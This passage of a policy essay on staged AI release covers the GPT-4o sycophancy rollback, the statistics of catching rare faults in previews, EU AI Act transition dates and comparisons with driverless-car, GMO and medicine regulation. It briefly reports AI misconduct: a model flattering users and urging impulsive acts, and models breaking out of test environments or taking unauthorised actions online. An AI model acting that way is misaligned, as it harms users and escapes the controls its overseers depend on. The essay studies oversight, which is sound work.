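### How many months a restriction buys

Restricting access to a model also becomes much less useful once somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable one, as CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) argues in the case of Mythos.

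In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It measured this on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The average difference was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on what the test measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. On cybersecurity, the most relevant subject here, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 that gap had been six to ten months.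 But Epoch's overall estimate has risen slightly from an earlier three months, so it is not clear that open models are catching up in general.

If the cybersecurity lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would have matched it between early August and early November 2026. That is probably too soon, because AISI compared open models with closed ones that had already come out, whereas Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because it was unusually capable. The Decoder reports later results in which Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was well behind the leading American models on cybersecurity. It also raises the possibility that distillation (training one model on another's outputs) helps explain the pattern. If open developers depend on distillation, withholding a model would lengthen the lag, because they would have no outputs to train on.

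So far, developers have usually ended their own restrictions well before open models could make them pointless. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 thirteen days after its preview began. The time open models take to catch up matters more for the versions with fewer safeguards, which both companies still give only to approved users. A delay of a few months can help if defenders use it to repair software, but a company that takes a year to install repairs will still be exposed when an open model catches up.

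### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented test of whether early stages reveal faults is an update OpenAI made to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI says it had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, it tested many small changes separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result.

An update to ChatGPT combined changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, stored memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the model from being too agreeable. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts,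 fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had several chances to notice before the launch:

- Its offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions without real users, generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new model. They seemed to like it.
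- Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some were more worried about a change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

OpenAI then had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good scores. It launched the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

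OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It watched the early signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the flawed model for up to five days, at a time when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

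A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up clicks. Users who enjoyed the flattery would still have approved of it, and the larger sample would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The small group of experts did better than the A/B test because they judged the model's behaviour rather than whether they enjoyed it. Their doubts gave OpenAI an early warning, but it had no rule that gave vague doubts any weight against good scores, and it made the wrong decision at the end of the early stages.

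Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treating behavioural problems, such as those involving deception or personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when it cannot measure them precisely and the A/B test looks good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, having not announced this one in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

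### How many sessions it takes to see a rare fault

Sycophancy was common, but most discussion of staged release concerns faults that are rare and serious, for which the size of a stage matters a great deal.

Suppose a fault occurs in a fraction p of sessions, and that sessions are independent of one another. The chance that one session is free of the fault is 1 − p, and the chance that n sessions all are is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

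1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| How often the fault occurs | In 10,000 sessions | In 300,000 sessions | In 10 million sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 10% | About 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 3% | 63% |

If a fault occurs in a fraction p of sessions, about 3/p sessions give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Similarly, a developer who sees no faults in n sessions can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, a preview of 10,000 sessions with no faults rules out only faults more common than about 1 in 3,300. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of being missed in that preview, but it will occur about 5,000 times in a week if 500 million people have one session each.

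Alenezi describes this kind of check as a validation gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects a system based on a finite sample. The gate is "statistically sound" at a chosen level if the chance of accepting an unacceptable system is no higher than that level. Suppose a developer requires a fault rate below 1 in 100,000 and will tolerate a 5% chance of passing a system that doesn't meet that requirement. If a single fault fails the system, the gate needs about 300,000 sessions. A stage that ends on a fixed date, regardless of the number of sessions, doesn't provide this guarantee.

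The formula also assumes that somebody recognises and reports the fault each time it occurs. If users or reviewers do so only one time in ten, the observed rate falls to one in a million, and the chance of learning about the fault from 300,000 sessions drops from 95% to 26%. In the GPT-4o trial, the share of users who recognised the sycophancy and reported it must have been very low.

Treating the sessions as independent is also optimistic. Suppose the 300,000 sessions all come from 20 companies, and the fault appears only with an unusual network configuration that one company in a hundred has. The chance that at least one of the 20 has it is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, regardless of how many sessions each company runs. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 companies.

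Anthropic's search of its own records shows both problems in practice. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that the company scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which models had reached the open internet. One evaluation can include many runs, so the fault rate was not necessarily four in 481 million. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations, so searching only other partners' evaluations would have found none of them, however many transcripts were searched.

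### Faults that a larger stage would still miss

In a two-week preview, nobody uses the model for more than two weeks, so the developer cannot learn whether people come to depend on it emotionally after six months, or whether programmers who rely on it get worse at finding their own mistakes. Adding users does not solve this. A thousand people using a model for 300 days and 300,000 people using it for one day both add up to 300,000 days of use, but only the first group could reveal a change that takes months. OpenAI said that with GPT-4o it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

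Continued learning makes slow effects harder to study, since the system may change during those six months. Solaiman adds that even when the effects appear, they may be difficult to trace to a particular system.

Other effects appear only when many people use the same model. If 1% of investors ask a chatbot which shares to buy, the answers hardly move the market. If half of them do and get similar answers, prices may swing, and advice that was harmless in the trial becomes harmful even though the model hasn't changed. An employer can easily read a few more job applications when some candidates write theirs with AI, but may give up reading them when everyone sends ten times as many. A trial with a small share of users cannot reproduce these conditions. The closest substitute is to release the model to everyone in one town or profession, so that users affect one another as they would after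 a full launch.

Early users may also use the model for different purposes than the public does. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that it had come to recognise how many people asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A preview for approved companies would include very few such conversations. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 1 in 1,000 conversations with people in crisis, and these make up 1% of public conversations. The fault then appears in 1 in 100,000 public conversations. If the preview includes no conversations with people in crisis, it cannot reveal the fault, however large it is.

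Targeted testing can find a fault like this with far fewer conversations. By the same shortcut, 3,000 realistic conversations about personal crises would give a 95% chance of seeing it, a hundredth of the number needed with ordinary public use. Testers could simulate these conversations, so no one in real distress would have to take part. But the developer has to think of this category of conversation first, and often learns that it exists from wide release.

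### Whether a stage caught a fault in 2026

Astra 6.1, a later version of GPT-6 Astra, is the clearest candidate for a case where staged release revealed a fault. OpenAI pulled it before release as "insufficiently aligned", in the words of thezvi's headline. The checks that come before any outsider has a model succeeded here, but this isn't evidence that previews for partners catch faults, because Astra 6.1 never reached that stage.

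The GPT-5.6 preview may have revealed a problem, but outsiders cannot tell whether the concerns that Altman said officials had raised involved a fault in the model, or whether such a fault would have mattered after launch.

However, a preview of one system reveals little about safeguards that the developer adds to the next. Amazon's researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that the Glasswing partners had not found in weeks of work with Mythos Preview. The partners could hardly have found it, because they were using Mythos Preview for security work, and Fable 5's new classifiers were meant to block requests of that kind.

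Sometimes a developer knows about a fault and releases the model anyway. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins during its tests partly to its models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, so, as with GPT-4o, people had noticed something relevant in advance. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by AISI, which had deliberately given it internet access. An early stage prevents harm only if somebody can respond to what it reveals by repairing the model or delaying the next stage.

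### What developers would have to publish

A stage can show whether the safeguards get in the way of honest work, and that common, quickly visible faults are absent from the kinds of use it included. It can also bound the rate of a rarer fault if the developer counts the sessions and knows how reliably people recognise the fault. It cannot show that a model is safe for users, tasks or periods it left out. How often stages have prevented harm in practice is a separate question, and developers hold nearly all the data needed to answer it.

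For each stage, developers would have to publish the number of users, organisations and sessions, how long people had used the model, and roughly what they used it for, as well as how many sessions anyone had checked and how. "Several weeks with trusted partners" could mean a few thousand similar requests or tens of millions of varied ones, and the chance of finding a fault would be very different in each case.

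The most informative record would list every serious fault found up to about a year after general availability, the stage at which someone first noticed it, and what the developer did next. For faults noticed only after the launch, the developer could search the records of earlier stages for signs of them. If 40 of 50 serious faults had first been noticed in a preview, staged release would have strong support. If most of the 50 were visible in the preview records but nobody had noticed them, better review would help more than longer previews. If they were absent from those records, the developer would need different early users or a different kind of test.

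To measure how often leaks happen, developers would have to report each case of unauthorised access, including when it began, when they discovered it and how many people had authorised access at the time. A few dozen such reports would replace the invented rate of one in 1,000 with a measured one. Developers could then weigh the benefit of enlarging a preview against the risk, since each additional partner makes it more likely that somebody finds a fault but also that somebody lets an outsider in.

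Comparing models that had long previews with models that had short ones could be misleading. Developers hold back the models that worry them most, so longer previews might be associated with more faults even if the previews worked. A fairer test would take updates of similar risk and randomly assign each a preview length, perhaps between one and four weeks. OpenAI already runs A/B tests on its updates, so it could try this with little new infrastructure.

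## Whether rules, records and forecasts can do without a single date

A launch date is the single day on which people agree a developer deployed a system. Lawmakers use it to set when duties begin and to separate old models from new ones. Researchers use it to plot progress, and forecasters use it to decide whose predictions were right. They do not all use "deployment" for the same event, so in this section the word means whatever it means in the law, study or forecast being discussed.

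### Old and new models in EU law

The AI Act has been taking effect in stages since 2025, and Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that further duties will start as late as 2030. For each stage, legislators had to decide how to treat products already in use. Under the amended rules in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, that treatment depends on when a provider first supplied the product.

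| Product | Counts as old if supplied before | Rule for old products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | The provider must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | The provider must mark the output as AI-generated by 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems | The start of the high-risk rules, in December 2027 or August 2028 | Exempt unless the design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 |

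Under these rules a developer benefits from an early launch date, although it would usually prefer a late one because its duties start then. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late to qualify as an existing model. If a European company had been using the model commercially in July as a preview partner, OpenAI could argue that it had placed the model on the market in time and had until 2027 to comply. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has argued this, but a developer could have reason to call the same preview "testing" under one law and "supply" under another.

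In July 2025, the law firm Simmons & Simmons complained in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) that nobody knew whether a modified version of an old model would keep the later deadline of 2027. The firm thought it should, because it would be "farcical" for a small change to bring duties that the original model escaped. The European Commission's guidelines, issued later that month, settled most of the question. The 2027 deadline covers an old model throughout its lifecycle, so later versions from the original provider keep it too. A version made by someone else counts as a separate model if it passes the one-third test, as a diagram in Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) shows.

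The lifecycle rule has an odd result. Suppose one developer released a model in July 2025 and has retrained it every month since, while another released a weaker model in September 2025 and never changed it. In early 2027 the first developer could be selling the more capable model and still have no duty to publish a summary of its training data, while the second has had that duty since release. The first developer's advantage is limited because the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026, and the exemption ends in August 2027, after which nobody needs to know when an old general-purpose model first reached the market.

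The rule for high-risk systems has no such end date for private users. A recruitment system that reaches the market the day before the rules start, and never changes significantly, stays exempt indefinitely. Its provider therefore has a reason to launch early and to call every later change minor.

### Release dates in trends

METR plots the length of the tasks that models can complete against the models' release dates, and Epoch AI plots scores on its Capabilities Index the same way. The release date is a reasonable choice because it is usually public, but models exist for varying lengths of time before release.

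Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public 105 days after its staff got an early version of Mythos Preview. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) used Epoch's archive of scores, sorted by release date, for eight leading developers on 24 benchmarks, and found that advances came about 3.4 months apart on average. Dating "Mythos-level" AI from the public release instead of from staff access therefore moves the date by about the average time between advances.

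The effect on a trend line depends on whether the gap between internal use and release stays the same. Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every d months and that developers release each model L months after their staff start using it. Plotting internal use instead of release moves the line L months to the left and leaves its slope alone. On any given day, the best model inside the companies scores

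2^(L/d)

times as high as the best one outside. If d is four months, a six-week gap makes the internal model about 27% better, and a six-month gap, like GPT-4's, makes it 2.8 times as good.

A change in the gap between internal use and release also alters the slope. Suppose two models entered internal use 36 months apart and capability doubled nine times between them, or once every 4 months. If the gap was 6 months for the earlier model and 1.5 months for the later one, their release dates would be 31.5 months apart, and capability would seem to double every 3.5 months. If the gap instead grew from 1.5 months to 6, capability would seem to double every 4.5 months. Progress would appear to speed up or slow down when only release policy had changed. One misplaced model among dozens would hardly change the slope, but in 2026 several of the leading developers began holding models back in the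 same few months.

Studies that compare a tested model with the best available one have a similar problem. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, defines the frontier as the highest-scoring model "publicly or commercially available" on the date of the study. For a study done on 1 May 2026, the frontier depends on whether Mythos Preview counts as commercially available when only chosen partners could use it. *Frontier Lag* also calculates a second frontier, limited to models that cost no more than ten times as much per token as the cheapest basic model on sale. A model can join this frontier months after its release if its price falls.

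A release date also does little to identify which system somebody tested. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) measures the age of evidence in days since a model's release, but warns that tools, memory and other parts around the model can change while its name stays the same. If one researcher tested Fable 5 on 10 June and another tested it on 10 July, they would give the same release date for systems with different safeguards. Some of the answers they recorded might have come from the fallback model, Opus 4.8.

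*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposes that release records track four milestones for each model: announcement, hosted availability, availability of the weights, and deployment by particular kinds of user. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and offered hosted access on 16 July 2026, then published the weights eleven days later. Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 linked AI chips, so a small laboratory that could download Kimi K3 in July might not be able to run it for years. Deployment is therefore the most informative milestone, but it is also the hardest to put a date on, because the date differs for each kind of user and changes when hardware gets cheaper.

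### Forecasts of when AI will arrive

A forecast needs an event that people can later agree has happened. The forecasting site Metaculus has a long-running question on when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". Requiring a public announcement makes the question answerable, but a developer could have such a system for a year without the question resolving.

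Researchers in the field think this kind of delay is likely. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants clearly addressed what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. Participants also named pressures against keeping models internal, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. The sample is small, and the choice may not be binary, since a company could sell a weaker version and keep the full one.

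A forecaster might think there is a 60% chance that a company will have a model able to do most AI research by the end of 2028, and a 50% chance that, if so, the company will release it by then. Her forecast for release should then be 30%. A reader could mistake that for scepticism about the technology, when it partly reflects a prediction about company policy. Asking about existence and release separately would prevent this misreading, but someone would still have to find out whether an unreleased model existed. An inspector or a whistleblower might reveal it only years later, so the question about existence would need a rule for late evidence.

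### Google's "experimental" model

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but did not publish a model card (also called a system card). Google had promised such reporting at least three times. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) explains that Google agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on major public releases of models more powerful than any before. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

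On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said that the model was an "experimental" release. According to TIME, she said that Google released such models in a limited way to collect feedback, had already run safety tests, and would publish a model card at the production launch. But a few days earlier, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

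Google published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, along with a version it called a "preview". *Open Letter Background Information*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development, describes this version as essentially the same as the experimental one. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes a Google spokesperson who called it "inaccurate" to say that the company had broken its commitments, and said that a fuller report would come "once per model family". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, worried that Google might then publish no separate report for versions it had retrained for coding or cybersecurity. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with detailed results, which reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvement in areas including hacking.

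In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians complained to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in an open letter that now has 63 signatories. The letter, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), argues that when anyone on the internet can use a frontier system, "it has been deployed in every meaningful sense". The signatories asked Google to adopt that definition, set a timetable for its safety reports, and say who outside the company tested each model and when.

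Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes its statement that its models undergo rigorous checks by the UK's AI Security Institute and others, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". The company also told TIME that the institute got the model only after 25 March. The institute's testing therefore came before deployment if "deployment" meant the later production launch, but not if it meant public access.

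The parliamentarians were right that a label should not decide whether a product that hundreds of millions of people can open has reached the public, and the White House promise referred to public releases in any case. Google's defence is stronger on timing, because the passages of the Seoul commitments cited in the letter promise "public transparency" without a deadline. Publishing the report on 25 March would have required a deadline as well as a definition of deployment. SB 53 now sets such a deadline for models above its threshold.

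OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 because, it said, the model was "not a frontier model". A developer could also call a model experimental when releasing it in July 2025 to postpone its safety report, then cite the same release to claim the EU's 2027 deadline. Regulators can prevent this by asking what people could do with the model on a given day and holding the developer to the same account of that day under every law.

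Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the signatories, compared Google's release to a car maker inviting the public to report when the brakes fail. California already defines when such an experiment on public roads becomes deployment.

### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, for testing without one, and for deployment. A company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Under the DMV rules, deployment begins when members of the public operate the cars or when the company sells, leases or charges for their use outside a testing programme. An empty test car can drive among pedestrians for years without counting as deployed, but the rules still cover it because testing has its own permit.

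The manufacturer applies to move to each stage, and the DMV decides. To test without a driver, the company must show, among other things, that it has tested the cars under controlled conditions and that someone can communicate with them remotely. To deploy the cars, it must describe the roads, speeds and conditions they can handle and certify that it has tested the cars enough to judge them safe. It needs further approval to expand beyond those limits.

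Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, went through these stages in San Francisco. It got its permit for driverless testing in October 2020 and its deployment permit in September 2021. The deployment permit at first covered only night-time driving at up to 30 miles an hour. The Public Utilities Commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides in June 2022, and for rides across the city at any hour in August 2023.

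On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, stating that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Officials said Cruise had not at first shown them the dragging. Cruise said it had played the full video. An inquiry commissioned by Cruise later found that its staff had tried to play the full video but had not pointed out the dragging.

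The permit for testing with a safety driver remained in force, so the DMV had moved Cruise back to an earlier stage without banning its cars altogether. A single launch date could not show that reversal, or which of the approvals between 2020 and 2023 mattered to a particular passenger or pedestrian.

AI lacks several things that make the permits workable. The DMV can limit a car to certain streets and hours, and a crash leaves a damaged car and usually witnesses. A general-purpose model does thousands of kinds of work on other people's computers, where a failure may leave no sign. Companies must also get the DMV's permission, whereas the US government cleared GPT-5.6 under a voluntary arrangement. Oversight in both fields had the same weakness, because the regulator depended on the company to report what its product had done.

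### Genetically modified organisms in the EU

The EU's Directive 2001/18 requires developers to introduce genetically modified organisms into the environment "step by step". They may loosen containment and increase the scale of release only if an evaluation of earlier steps shows that the next one can go ahead. For a crop, this usually means moving from the laboratory and greenhouse to small field trials, then larger ones, and finally to the market.

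The crop moves to each new step on the basis of evidence from the previous one, and different authorities decide at different steps. A field trial needs authorisation from the national authority of the country where it takes place. Consent to sell the crop covers the whole Union, so other member states can object, and the Commission may then have to settle the matter. This consent lasts at most ten years before the company has to apply for renewal, and the company must monitor the crop during that time.

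The directive defines "placing on the market" much as the AI Act does, but it expressly excludes supply exclusively for an authorised field trial. A company can therefore give seed to a farmer for such a trial without placing it on the market. California's exception for evaluating a frontier model has a similar purpose, but the field trial needs its own permit, whereas a developer can give a model to an outside tester without asking for permission.

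Seeds and pollen can spread and reproduce after the developer has lost control of them. This makes the directive a good comparison for open weights, which people can copy without limit, and a poor one for a hosted model that the developer can switch off. Field trials also measure fairly specific things, such as how far pollen travels or whether the crop harms particular insects. A model's surroundings, by contrast, include people who are trying to misuse it, and a new tool can suddenly change what it does.

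The EU's experience also shows the risk of giving so many authorities a say. Farmers there commercially grow only one genetically modified crop, an insect-resistant maize that the EU first approved in 1998. Public opposition and national bans explain much of this, so it does not show that the step-by-step principle stops useful products. But a similar procedure for AI could keep a model in limited access for years, for reasons unrelated to its test results.

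### Medicines and adaptive licensing

A new medicine normally goes through three phases of human trials before sale. Phase 1 tests safety and dosage in a few dozen people. Phase 2 checks up to a few hundred patients for signs that the medicine works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or existing treatment in hundreds or thousands. Whether the medicine advances depends on the results. The company chooses whether to continue, but regulators and ethics committees have to authorise the trials. In the EU, the Commission then decides whether the medicine can be marketed, on the advice of the European Medicines Agency.

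Even that permission can be provisional. The EU can grant a conditional authorisation on less complete data for a medicine that meets a serious unmet need, if the benefit of having it now outweighs the risk. The authorisation lasts one year at a time, and the company has to finish the missing studies.

Hans-Georg Eichler, then the agency's senior medical officer, and colleagues wanted to go further. In *Adaptive licensing* (2012), they object that ordinary licensing turns an experimental treatment into a supposedly proven one overnight, although doctors know little more about it than they did the day before. They propose approving a medicine early for a limited group of patients, collecting data as those patients use it, and widening or narrowing the licence as the uncertainty falls. The agency piloted the approach between 2014 and 2016.

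This is the closest of the comparisons to staged release, and it has the same weakness. A provisional stage protects people only if somebody can end it quickly, and regulators find it hard to withdraw a product that people already use. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. In 2019 a larger trial found no benefit, but the FDA did not withdraw the approval until April 2023.

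Medicines differ from AI models in ways that make them easier to regulate. A pill has a fixed composition and a stated use, so the results of a trial in 2026 still apply to it in 2030. (The FDA needed its separate change control plans for devices whose software changes.) A medicine also mostly affects the patient who takes it, so a randomised trial can count heart attacks among its participants. A trial of a model could not easily count the people outside it whom a user had defrauded. The trial phases still suggest the useful habit of stating, before each stage, how many people it needs and what result would stop it.

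### One date, several gates or continuous duties

The simplest reform would keep a single date and define it properly, for example as the first day on which anyone outside the developer could use the model other than to evaluate it. Under that definition, Google deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro by 25 March 2025, whatever it called the release. A single date is easy to enter in a register and to plot. Transition rules also need a cutoff, because a model has to count as either old or new. But one date cannot show that Cruise lost its driverless permits and kept another, or that approved defenders got more of Astra than the public did. If all duties start on that date, they start too late for internal use and perhaps too early for a preview with twenty partners.

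Duties are better tied to several dated gates than to a single date. Internal use, first outside access, general availability and publication of the weights could each have a date and a duty attached. Each date could be disputed, but those disputes would probably be easier to settle, because "could anyone without an invitation open the model on 25 March?" has a clearer answer than "was it deployed?" The gates have to depend on what people can do rather than on release names, because developers choose those names. The gates also leave gaps. A model can spread from a thousand firms to a million without passing a new gate, unless the law adds user thresholds, and a system can reach outside systems during a test, as OpenAI's agents did when they reached Hugging Face.

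Continuous duties fill those gaps. The AI Act requires providers to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, and the quarterly summaries of internal risk under SB 53 are due even before a release. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) also requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Because the deadline runs from discovery, nobody has to decide whether the model was deployed. But the law covers only a few kinds of incident. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, with no deaths, injuries or enormous losses, would count only if the model had deceived its own developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

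Continuous duties still have a starting date, but an earlier one, which in the EU is the start of the large pre-training run. That date is harder to manipulate than a launch date because the developer has to reserve huge amounts of computing power for the run. However, outsiders cannot see when the run starts. Fixed reporting intervals, like California's, make continuous duties easier to enforce.

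Legal duties are therefore best tied to the gates, with periodic reports between them and incident reports at any time. Suppose a developer starts internal use in January, gives twenty partners access in March and opens the model to everyone in June. It would owe a confidential risk assessment in January, a system card in March and evidence about public misuse in June, as well as a report every three months. If the model broke into another company's servers during a test in February, the developer would have to report it within days. Calling the March preview "experimental" would not change any of these duties.

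Researchers who plot trends can keep using one date per model if they choose the same event for every model and record the dates of the other events, so that readers can replot the trend. Forecasters can specify in the question which event they mean. Both depend on developers publishing when internal use and partner access began, which Anthropic did only in part for Mythos Preview. SB 53 requires a release date in the transparency report, but not either of those dates. Adding them would be almost no burden to a developer once the model is public, because competitors can no longer learn much from them by then.
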